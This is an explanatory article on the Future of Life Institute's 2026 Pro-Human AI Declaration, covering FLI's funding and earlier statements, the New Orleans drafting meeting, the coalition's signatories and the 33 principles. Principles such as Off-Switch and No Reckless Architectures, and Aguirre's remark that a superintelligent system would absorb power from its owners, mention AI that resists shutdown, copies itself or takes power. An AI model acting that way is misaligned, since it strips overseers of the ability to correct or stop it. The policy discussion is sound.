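# The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026

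## The Future of Life Institute and its earlier statements on AI

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is a statement of 33 principles for keeping people in control of artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, released it on 4 March 2026 with the signatures of people who rarely agree, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and people from the teachers' and actors' unions, evangelical churches and the consumer group Public Citizen. By 5 December 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed.

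FLI has been organizing public statements about AI since the mid-2010s. In 2017 it drew up principles with people from the leading AI laboratories. By 2026 it was bringing unions, churches and political activists together to oppose what those laboratories were doing.

### What FLI is

FLI's board members founded it in 2014 and launched it at MIT that May, according to FLI's *Our history*. Two of them usually speak for it: Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and AI researcher, and Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Tegmark was still president in October 2025, but by March 2026 he was chair and Aguirre was president and chief executive. FLI's *Our people* lists the other three board members as Meia Chita-Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

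FLI's stated mission is to steer powerful technologies toward benefiting life and away from extreme, large-scale risks. In its early years it worked on nuclear weapons as well as AI, and in 2017 it rallied 3,700 scientists behind the UN treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. It now works mainly on AI. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, FLI describes a continuous path from the harms of today's systems, such as addiction and job losses, to catastrophe from systems nobody can control. It also denies any affiliation with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, or with longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call FLI's work "AI doomerism" and argue that it will slow innovation and help China, as the newspaper Dawn reported in *Left, right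 and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

FLI was a small charity for its first seven years. Elon Musk gave the seed money for its first grants to AI safety researchers, and the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* show total donations of no more than $3.3 million in any year up to 2020. In 2021 it took in $670.5 million. Most of that presumably came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. FLI's *Finances* describes his gift that year as unconditional and calls him its largest donor by far.

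It is less clear where the money is held today. FLI's accounts for 2022 record $372.7 million in grants to other charities, and at the end of 2024 FLI itself held only $6.35 million in assets. Yet it spent $46.2 million in 2025, raised little, and covered the difference from what it calls "funds functioning as an endowment". The most likely explanation is that an affiliated organization holds most of the endowment. Tegmark's pay for 2024, $457,840, also came from a related organization. FLI spent more than half of the 2025 total, $26.7 million, on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach.

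FLI refuses money from governments and AI companies, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it would turn down. It says Buterin has no part in its decisions. Unlike FLI's other donors, Tallinn has also sat on the board from the start.

FLI is a 501(c)(3) organization under American tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* absolutely bars such charities from taking part, directly or indirectly, in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. A charity that does so can lose its tax exemption and owe special taxes. Charities may still hold public forums, publish voter guides and register voters, as long as none of this favors a candidate.

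FLI's opponents do not face this restriction. Chase Hardin, FLI's US communications manager, complained in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026) that political action committees with technology money were working to elect candidates who oppose regulation. FLI can respond with advertisements about the issue, for which it set aside up to $8 million in February 2026, but it cannot tell viewers whom to vote for.

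### Asilomar, 2017: principles written with the industry

In January 2017 FLI brought together AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers at Asilomar, California. The meeting was a sequel to FLI's Puerto Rico meeting two years earlier. *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) credits "AI leaders and scholars" with developing and agreeing on the result. The account is by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group whose founders took part in the meeting.

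FLI's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles, of which five concern research, thirteen concern ethics and values, and five concern what the drafters called longer-term issues. It reads like colleagues setting standards for themselves. Under the heading of race avoidance, teams building AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Designers and builders are "stakeholders" in the moral consequences of their systems, with a responsibility to shape them. Nobody at Asilomar proposed forbidding the most powerful systems. AI that improves or copies itself was to be subject to strict safety and control measures, and superintelligence was acceptable if its makers served widely shared ethical ideals and the benefit of all humanity.

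People inside the companies could sign that statement. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google and Elon Musk signed it, as did Stephen Hawking, and research leaders at Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed it. FLI now counts 5,720 signatures.

The most tangible outcome was a resolution by California's legislature, which endorsed the principles on 30 August 2018 with a unanimous vote in the state senate. FLI's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the step historic but conceded that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Five years later, FLI quoted its own Asilomar text, which said that advanced AI should be planned for with care and resources to match its importance, and added that this "is not happening".

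### The pause letter, 2023: a request to the laboratories

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, earlier that month. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key players. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose it.

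The proposed six-month pause was narrower than commonly thought. FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it covered neither AI research in general nor products already on the market. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit compliance. The signers also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI output and liability for harm.

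FLI was still trying to persuade the companies. In its letter, it quoted OpenAI's remark that, at some point, developers might need outside review and slower growth, and replied, "We agree. That point is now." But it also took a harder line in the same letter, writing that decisions about replacing human work and human minds "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It's not obvious that FLI had chosen between these two approaches.

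More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, but two months later all three signed a one-sentence statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit their companies to any specific action.

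No pause followed, and Musk went on to found his own AI laboratory, xAI. In FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Aguirre said the companies admitted the risks yet were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how such a slowdown might occur". FLI could point to congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law. Russell thought governments had finally started paying attention. Gary Marcus, a New York University psychologist who had also signed, was less impressed, saying, "No new laws have passed."

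The letter changed what politicians talked about but did not get companies to meet its central demand. FLI changed its requests accordingly, and by September 2023 it was asking governments to register large concentrations of computing power, audit AI systems for risk and require licenses before companies deployed them. Tegmark still wanted "every concerned party" included when world leaders met in Britain that autumn to discuss AI safety.

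FLI also gained new allies in January 2024, about two years before the declaration, when it began a campaign to ban deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. Its partners included the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the youth network Encode Justice and a group named the Christian Partnership.

### The Statement on Superintelligence, 2025: a demand for prohibition

On 22 October 2025 FLI published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is one sentence long, with a paragraph of context above it. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and when the project has "strong public buy-in".

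Superintelligence here means AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, though FLI's wording has varied. The context paragraph refers to systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which FLI's website now dates to March 2026, uses the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks". Tegmark told reporters in March 2026 that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". That claim requires the stricter definition, and even that leaves out manual work unless robots advance enough to do it.

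Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the 2025 statement set no time limit on its demand. It also required the public's agreement, even if experts thought the technology was safe, whereas the pause letter had required only that experts assess its safety. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," Aguirre said at the launch. "We did."

Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" referred to a poll that FLI released the same day. In the poll, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark's claim overstates this result, because he seems to have counted everyone who did not support the status quo as an opponent of the race.

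The signers disagreed about how much they were asking for. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another scientist who signed wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Both readings fit the sentence because a prohibition with conditions works as a safety requirement if the conditions can be met, but otherwise amounts to a ban.

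The signers had changed even more than the demand. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed again, joined by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Bannon, Rice and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck also signed, as did the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Bloomberg named the prince and Hinton in its headline, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

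It is uncertain how many members of the public signed the statement. The newsletter reported over 50,000. In the summer of 2026, the statement's site showed 71,390, while FLI's main site showed 134,015.

No government had imposed the prohibition by the time FLI released the declaration in March 2026, and the declaration repeated the demand almost unchanged. The 2025 statement called for scientific consensus that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, while the declaration calls for consensus that it *can* be. Read literally, the new condition is weaker, because something that can be done safely may still be done unsafely.

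### The "race to replace"

The declaration's preamble also calls the project of FLI's opponents the "race to replace". It describes a path on which companies competing to build and sell AI displace people, first as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs and decision-making roles, while power concentrates in "unaccountable institutions and their machines".

FLI had been warning about races since Asilomar, but in 2017 and 2023 its worry was that laboratories in a hurry would neglect safety, a problem they could in principle solve by cooperating. A race to replace people, by contrast, is objectionable even if every system works as intended. The phrase also covers far more than superintelligence, so a teacher or a pastor can object to such a race without any view on whether machines will one day escape human control. Several companies say openly that they want to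 build superintelligence, but the claim that they are racing to replace people is FLI's account of where this leads.

The declaration reuses some of the Asilomar wording, and the edits show how FLI's view of AI companies had hardened. The 2017 principle on failures held that if an AI system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why". The 2026 version adds "as well as who is responsible". The Asilomar principles described AI builders as stakeholders, while the declaration would make them legally liable and, in some cases, subject their executives to criminal penalties. It would also bar developers from building self-improving systems, which the Asilomar signers would have allowed under strict controls.

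In Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), the press release for the declaration, Aguirre called the pro-human movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans". FLI had invited labor, religious and political leaders to New Orleans to settle the text, and its staff now includes a labor organizer and a liaison to faith groups. None of the supporters named in the release was an AI company. But one of the four names FLI displays at the top of the declaration's page is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's AI division.

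## How the coalition was assembled and the text agreed

Max Tegmark recruited much of the coalition himself, in private conversations over several months. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article in The Verge, draws on interviews with FLI's organizers and some of the people they approached. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), told Nguyen that the union "spent a lot of time talking to" Tegmark. AFT already had what it calls "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools, and Weingarten found FLI's outlook remarkably similar. She said the two organizations had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

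Joe Allen came from the other end of American politics. He had covered technology for Bannon's show War Room and was a senior fellow at Humans First, which then described itself as a nonpartisan campaign group on AI. Tegmark invited him to a trial meeting in Manhattan and later to the main gathering in New Orleans. The organizers presumably wanted to see whether people who disagree on almost everything else could talk about AI. Almost no other details of the Manhattan meeting are public, not even its date.

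Hardin describes several in-person workshops that produced the text, followed by a gathering in New Orleans "to ratify it". NBC News reports in *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026) that the drafters included the Congress of Christian Leaders, AFT and the Progressive Democrats of America, and that FLI brought them together and facilitated the work. (The article discloses that a nonprofit with FLI funding pays for the reporter's fellowship, and says neither organization had any input.) Weingarten worked on the draft but could not get to New Orleans.

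### Three days in New Orleans

About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. FLI's own copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and the event's web page are both dated 26–28 January 2026. These dates come from the organizers, so they are better evidence than Nguyen's "early January". The program opened with an afternoon check-in and an evening reception, so participants had at most two full days to work on the principles.

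The guests did not know who else was coming until they arrived. They included conservative academics, church leaders, union representatives, pro-Trump commentators and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. FLI does not seem to have explained the secrecy publicly. One likely reason is that, with an advance guest list, people would have had grounds to stay away, or their own supporters would have had time to talk them out of going.

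The meeting also ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A union official or a pastor could therefore concede a point to an opponent without being publicly named. But there are no public minutes, and outsiders cannot tell which principles people disputed or who gave way.

Nguyen reported that the guest list was private, but the event's web page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* names 100 people, in alphabetical order as far as the letter T. Twelve worked for FLI and six for Worldview Studio, a company that helped run the event, leaving 82 guests. Some of them may not have attended, since Nguyen's figure for the whole meeting is lower.

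The range is still wide. The list includes the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the ACLU on many issues. It includes people from the progressive Roosevelt Institute, the conservative journal American Affairs, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, and The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It also includes parents' groups; Sinai and Synapses, a rabbi-led group that connects religion and science; and PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

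### Keeping the AI companies out

FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice". At earlier conferences on AI and society, she had noticed that corporations' views eventually dominated the discussion, "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities". She wanted the participants to come from civil society organizations that AI was already disrupting.

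Aguirre gave a more political reason. He said the declaration was not an attempt to redo the Asilomar principles of 2017, which FLI had written with industry researchers. Some of those researchers now ran large corporations that were racing each other and had shareholders to satisfy. He thought that only the US government could have restrained these corporations, and that the Trump administration had chosen to back them. "The only thing that's a real threat are other companies," he said.

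The large AI developers had no part in writing the text, but the policy did not exclude everyone from the industry. The event's list includes the heads of two small AI firms, Conjecture and Servitium AI. FLI also did not stop industry employees from signing, and by May 2026 the signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* included people who gave their employers as Google, Google DeepMind and Meta.

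Javorsky's worry is reasonable, because these companies have far more money than a parents' group or a church. Several guests were AI researchers who could judge whether a demand made technical sense, but with the companies excluded, nobody could say on behalf of a large developer which demands it would accept, which it would fight and which it already met. The exclusion also made agreement easier, since almost everyone in the room was approving limits that would apply to others.

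### What the participants discussed

Richardson's *Keep the Future Human* gives the most detailed account of the discussions. She is communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which works on religion and global policy. The forum's association signed the declaration, so her account is a friendly one. Following the Chatham House Rule, she attributes remarks only to Aguirre, who opened the meeting.

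Aguirre began by saying that AI, as a tool, could speed up drug development and cancer treatment and help with education and climate change. He complained that many companies had stopped trying to build tools and were instead trying to build replacements for people. He described the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, as a race to replace human work, and the race to superintelligence as a race for power. He argued that whoever won the race to superintelligence would be disappointed, because a superintelligent system would tend to absorb power from its owners. He then asked the participants for a declaration by the end of the meeting.

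Participants worked through three questions. The first was whether AI would concentrate wealth and power or spread them. They worried that companies with self-improving systems could escape the ordinary limits of economic competition, and saw unions and community organizations as possible counterweights. They also complained that AI was drawing investment away from fields such as biotechnology. They praised AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example of AI that benefits the public.

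The second question concerned human dignity, and the discussion was closer to theology than to policy. Participants argued that being a person depends on vulnerability, love and community as well as reasoning, so a machine that reasons better than people still lacks what matters most. They discussed chatbots that imitate intimacy, and the danger that free-speech protection for chatbots would blur the legal line between persons and machines. They considered religious communities essential partners because people trust them, though many congregations feel unprepared to deal with AI.

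The third was about personal agency, freedom and privacy. Some participants compared large technology platforms to medieval manors, whose owners collect most of the value while everybody else gets the bare minimum. They talked about a "Magna Carta" for the digital age and giving people a real say over how companies use their data.

These questions closely match the declaration's second, third and fourth themes, on concentrated power, human experience, and agency and liberty. The first theme, keeping humans in charge, is closer to Aguirre's opening speech. Richardson's account contains little about company liability, the fifth theme, and the drafters may have settled most of it in the earlier workshops.

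Some of what participants discussed did not reach the final text. None of the 33 principles mentions unions, manufacturing or investment in biotechnology. Allen told Nguyen that participants quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal autonomous weapons, but the declaration has no general principle on such weapons. It requires only that AI systems be unable to control weapons of mass destruction.

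### The vote

According to Nguyen, 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position in the declaration. About 90 people attended, so five or six did not approve it.

The published accounts do not explain whether people voted on each principle by secret ballot or by a show of hands, whether they could abstain, how much support a principle needed to be kept, or which principle came last. Richardson does not mention a vote and writes only of a "final proclamation" at the end of the conference.

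If FLI's own staff voted, they would have raised the figure only slightly. Without 12 staff members all voting yes, 94% becomes roughly 93%. A more serious problem is that the figure covers only the principles that ended up in the declaration. It doesn't show how often participants rejected other principles, or the organizers withdrew them after an argument, if either happened.

Allen told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly everyone agreed, but he told NBC News that the declaration was "the product of painstaking consensus". Both descriptions are plausible if the hard bargaining took place in the drafting workshops, since the drafters would have had a good idea of what each side could accept by the time the full group met.

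### What FLI wrote and what the participants shaped

FLI wrote the preamble. The event's web page labels it as FLI's, and the copy dated New Orleans has the institute's name under it. The phrase "race to replace" and the claim that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself" are therefore FLI's. Participants voted on principles, and there is no sign that they voted on the preamble's account of the industry's motives.

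The principles are harder to attribute to particular groups. FLI carried some over from its earlier texts, including the demand to prohibit superintelligence. Others, such as those on faith communities and family bonds, resemble nothing in FLI's earlier statements and fit the concerns of the religious and family groups. Those groups may have proposed them, but this is an inference from the wording, because no public drafts show who proposed what.

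FLI seems to have changed little in the text after the New Orleans meeting. The campaign group Ekō's petition page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* links to FLI's copy of the text, which Ekō dates to 28 January, the last day of the meeting. The principles in that copy match those FLI released five weeks later.

The declaration states above its principles that the signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles", so a signer can support it while disliking the wording of a principle, or even its substance. The Project Liberty Institute, a group that works on technology and democracy, for example, signed "in strong support of its animating vision" but added that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they could become policy.

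The version on the declaration's website in May 2026 had no author's name under the preamble and lacked the sentence about the spirit of the principles. Visitors may have missed both qualifications and could easily have taken the whole text, including the preamble, for the coalition's joint work.

### Who came and who signed

Attending the New Orleans event did not commit guests to signing. A comparison of the guest list with the signatures on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* as of May 2026 shows that 51 of the 82 listed guests had signed in their own names, and another eight worked for organizations that had signed. Neither the remaining 23 guests nor their organizations had signed.

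The ACLU and the Heritage Foundation, the two organizations that best illustrate the breadth of the meeting, had not signed the declaration, and neither had the people they sent. The same was true of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Roosevelt Institute, the Institute for Law & AI, the parents' group ParentsTogether and The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

In other cases individuals signed but their employers did not. This happened at the Center for AI Safety, at the Omidyar Network, which funds work on technology policy, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups warning about superintelligence. Similarly, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed but the AFL-CIO labor federation itself did not.

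A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. Large organizations often need board approval to sign joint statements, and some avoid them altogether. Still, these numbers are far below the 94% approval in private. Publicly endorsing 33 demands alongside political opponents is harder than approving them under the Chatham House Rule.

### What Weingarten and Allen wanted from it

Weingarten accepted that drawback because she wanted what she called a "key demanding coalition", an alliance of political opponents who make the same demands of the government. On its own, AFT might have made some progress on child safety, but one union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers. If other unions, religious organizations and some conservatives joined in, they would have reason to worry. Because the government would not act, she told Nguyen, "the people have to force the government to do it",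 and she wanted to start with the declaration.

Members of such a coalition only have to want some of the same laws, and they can want them for different reasons. A teachers' union and an evangelical church, for example, can both oppose chatbots that exploit children's attachment even if they disagree about schools.

Allen hoped for something larger but was more doubtful that FLI could produce it. He warned the group in New Orleans that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement". He said organizers could at most inspire one, and that no amount of money, media or social engineering would create it. He thought a founding document could help by setting the tone. His message was awkward for his hosts, who launched their multimillion-dollar advertising campaign less than two weeks after the meeting.

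### Does agreement in the room show wide agreement?

The speed of the agreement impressed nearly everyone who has talked about it. Allen compared AI to poison in the water supply, which most people oppose whatever their party. Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America and attended the meeting, could not foresee political opposition to the declaration from the left or the right.

There are good reasons to discount this. FLI chose the guests, and roughly a third of those listed worked for organizations devoted to AI, most of them concerned with its risks. Only four came from Heritage, American Affairs and War Room, the best-known conservative names on the list. People who accept an AI safety group's secret invitation to a three-day meeting are also more likely than most to think AI is a serious problem.

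The text also made agreement easier. Few people would vote against sharing the benefits of AI broadly, and the declaration does not choose between the opposite ideas that socialists and free-market conservatives have of how to do it. Javorsky kept hearing participants say that they would not "have the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right first. Putting off these disagreements is a sensible way to hold a coalition together, but they will return when somebody has to write a law.

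The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes a meeting that Humans First held in a New York church hall in March to show that AI was too important for party politics. Allen represented the pro-Trump right, and one of the organizers had become known through the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. Both men are on the New Orleans list. Exactly a month after the meeting, Humans First announced that it was becoming an organization of "grassroots conservatives" working for an "America First AI policy".

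That is one group, and other cross-party alliances lasted longer. Sanders and Bannon both called for stronger oversight of AI at the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The New Orleans vote shows that activists from hostile camps could approve the same list of demands, which was far from certain beforehand. It doesn't show how many Americans agree with those demands. Javorsky accepted this, saying of the principles that "you have to actually validate those with real people", and FLI commissioned a poll in February to try to do so.

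## The five themes and 33 principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the New Orleans participants approved, consists of a two-paragraph preamble and 33 principles under five headings. Most of the principles are one sentence long. A legislator could copy a few of them into a bill with little change, but others set a goal and give no method for reaching it.

### The preamble

According to the preamble, humanity must choose between two paths. The first is the race to replace, which FLI says endangers social stability, national security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy and democratic government, as well as childhood, family, faith and community. That list includes a concern of nearly every group in the coalition. On the second path, companies build "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that help people do more, and those who hold technological power answer to human values and needs.

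FLI's copy links to sources for only one claim, that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. The sources are a YouTube video and *The Merge*, a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about people merging with machines. Altman is certainly influential, but merging with machines is closer to altering humanity than to replacing it.

### The principles, theme by theme

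Eight of the 33 principles are prohibitions. Twelve give companies a duty or hold them responsible for harm, and three give users rights. The other ten are broad aims that describe a good result without saying what anyone must do to achieve it. Some principles could fit in more than one group. Right to Grow, for example, is worded as a prohibition despite its title.

Keeping Humans in Charge, the opening theme, has seven principles.

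| Principle | What it calls for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Human Control Is Non-Negotiable | Humanity stays in control, and people choose whether and how to hand decisions to AI | Aim |
| Meaningful Human Control | People have the authority and the ability to understand, guide, forbid and override AI systems | Aim |
| No Superintelligence Race | No development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | Prohibition |
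| Off-Switch | Human operators can promptly shut down powerful systems | Duty |
| No Reckless Architectures | No systems designed to be able to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | Prohibition |
| Independent Oversight | Outside review, with real power to forbid, before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that people may not be able to control | Duty |
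| Capability Honesty | Companies describe accurately what their systems can and cannot do | Duty |

Meaningful Human Control requires people to have the ability to control an AI system as well as permission to do so. An employee lacks this control if they are formally allowed to overrule the system but cannot understand its output or have only two seconds to decide. Independent Oversight would apply unusually early, before developers build a system as well as before they release it.

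The scope of No Reckless Architectures depends on the word "designed". Developers rarely program a model to copy itself or evade shutdown, but these abilities may emerge when they train it to be generally capable. The principle forbids very little if it covers only deliberate design, but it might apply to products already on sale if it covers any system that turns out to have these abilities. According to Richardson, Aguirre told the New Orleans participants that models such as Anthropic's Claude could already write and improve their own code.

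Avoiding Concentration of Power has six principles, and five of them are broad aims.

| Principle | What it calls for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No AI Monopolies | No monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation and endanger entrepreneurs | Aim |
| Shared Prosperity | People share broadly in the wealth AI creates | Aim |
| No Corporate Welfare | No exemptions from regulatory oversight and no government bailouts for AI corporations | Prohibition |
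| Genuine Value Creation | Developers give priority to solving real problems | Aim |
| Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions | Changes to work, society and civic life need democratic support, not a decree from a company or a government | Aim |
| Avoid Societal Lock-In | AI development does not severely limit humanity's future options or permanently reduce people's say over their future | Aim |

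Lock-in means a change that later generations cannot undo, such as dependence on a system that nobody can switch off any more. No Corporate Welfare is the only principle here that forbids a specific act. It applies to governments, because only they can grant exemptions or bailouts.

Protecting the Human Experience has seven principles. Most of them concern children and chatbots.

| Principle | What it calls for | Kind |
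|---|---|---|
| Defense of Family and Community Bonds | AI does not take the place of family, friends, faith communities and local ties | Aim |
| Child Protection | Companies may not exploit or harm children through AI interactions that create emotional attachment or leverage | Prohibition |
| Right to Grow | AI companies may not stunt children's physical, mental or social growth or deprive them of experiences they need at critical ages | Prohibition |
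| Pre-Deployment Safety Testing | Chatbots undergo tests before release for suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness, escalating crises and other known harms | Duty |
| Bot-or-Not Labeling | Clear labels on AI-generated content that people could reasonably take for human work | Duty |
| No Deceptive Identity | AI identifies itself as artificial and not a professional, and claims no experiences it lacks | Duty |
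| No Behavioral Addiction | AI does not cause compulsive use through manipulation, flattery or attachment | Prohibition |

The testing principle compares chatbots to drugs. In the United States, the maker of a new drug must test it and then persuade the Food and Drug Administration to approve it. The declaration requires tests but doesn't say who would judge the results or whether a bad result would block a chatbot's release.

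The six principles of Human Agency and Liberty range from personal data to the legal status of machines.

| Principle | What it calls for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No AI Personhood | No legal personhood for AI systems, and no systems designed so that they deserve it | Prohibition |
| Trustworthiness | AI is transparent, accountable, reliable and free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests" | Aim |
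| Liberty | AI does not curtail individual liberty, speech, religious practice or association | Right |
| Data Rights and Privacy | People can see, correct and delete their personal data, including in training sets and in conclusions drawn from it | Right |
| Psychological Privacy | AI may not exploit data about users' mental or emotional states | Right |
| Avoiding Enfeeblement | AI makes its users more capable, not weaker | Aim |

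Legal personhood is the status that lets an entity hold rights and duties in law, as people and corporations do. The Pro-Human AI Declaration opposes granting it to machines, and also opposes systems that would *deserve* it. The second position allows for the possibility that a machine might one day have a moral claim to personhood. Refusing that claim would be an injustice, which the declaration presumably aims to avoid by keeping such machines from existing.

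Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies has seven principles and no broad aims.

| Principle | What it calls for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| No Liability Shield | Those who deploy AI cannot use it to escape legal responsibility for their actions | Duty |
| Developer Liability | Developers and deployers are liable for defects, false claims about capabilities and inadequate safety controls, with time limits that allow for slow-emerging harm | Duty |
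| Personal Liability | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm | Duty |
| Independent Safety Standards | Independent standards and rigorous oversight govern AI development | Duty |
| No Regulatory Capture | AI companies may not have undue influence over the rules that govern them | Prohibition |
| Failure Transparency | When AI causes harm, people can find out why and who is responsible | Duty |
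| AI Loyalty | AI systems doing the work of professions such as medicine, finance, law or therapy fulfill those professions' duties to clients | Duty |

A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing or prosecuting someone. If a user becomes dependent on a chatbot over several years, a deadline counted from the first use could pass before anybody recognizes the harm. Legislators often address this by counting from when the victim discovered the injury, or should have discovered it.

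AI Loyalty depends on the idea of a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put another person's interests ahead of one's own. Trustees owe it to beneficiaries, and lawyers owe it to clients. The principle lists four obligations under this heading:

- mandated reporting, meaning that certain professionals must tell the authorities about suspected child abuse and similar dangers
- a duty of care, or reasonable competence and caution
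- disclosure of conflicts of interest
- informed consent, which means explaining the risks before a client or patient agrees

Not all four are fiduciary duties in the legal sense, since mandated reporting, for example, comes from separate statutes. But the intention is clear enough: a company that sells an AI financial adviser, for instance, should not be able to make it recommend whichever investment pays the company most.

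### Thirty-three or thirty-four?

Hardin's press release gives the number of principles as 33, as does *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*, a Future of Life Institute newsletter issue published about a month later. Dawn reported 34 the day after the launch. Nguyen described "a concise document with five guidelines", counting only the themes.

The extra principle probably comes from the conference version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, on the New Orleans event's web page. That version lists Capability Honesty under both the first and fifth themes, in the same words, so it has 34 entries but only 33 different principles. Capability Honesty fits both themes because people need honest information to control a system and companies owe it to their customers. FLI's published text lists it only under the first theme, so 33 is the correct count.

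### Which principles could become law as written

The choice of "must" or "should" is a poor guide to a principle's legal force. Fifteen principles use "must" and another fourteen use "should". The prohibition on superintelligence and the criminal penalties for executives both use "should". The Trustworthiness principle uses "must", yet no court could determine when an AI system is free from perverse interests. "Shall", the traditional verb in statutes, appears once, in Independent Safety Standards.

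Several of the principles have AI itself as their grammatical subject, as in "AI must not curtail individual liberty", which leaves open whom they bind. A court cannot fine or imprison software, so a legislator would have to decide for each of these principles whether the duty falls on the developer, the business that deploys the system or the person using it. Those choices would determine who pays when something goes wrong, and the companies involved would fight over them.

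The opening clause of No AI Personhood is the closest to finished law, since a state could enact it almost word for word once it had defined an AI system. The state could use the definition already in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, from the Center for Humane Technology, keeps that definition. The center, a nonprofit that campaigns on the design of technology, signed the declaration.

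That definition is very broad. The breadth is harmless in a ban on personhood, since nobody is proposing rights for simple systems such as spam filters. It would be a problem for the Off-Switch principle, which applies to "powerful" systems, and for the Independent Oversight principle, which applies to "highly autonomous" ones. The declaration doesn't define either term.

No Liability Shield would also be fairly easy to write into law, since it amounts to barring a company from defending itself in court by blaming its AI system. Bot-or-Not Labeling has a usable test, because judges and juries often decide what a reasonable person would think. A labeling bill would still have to specify who attaches the label and how much machine editing makes a person's article or photograph AI-generated.

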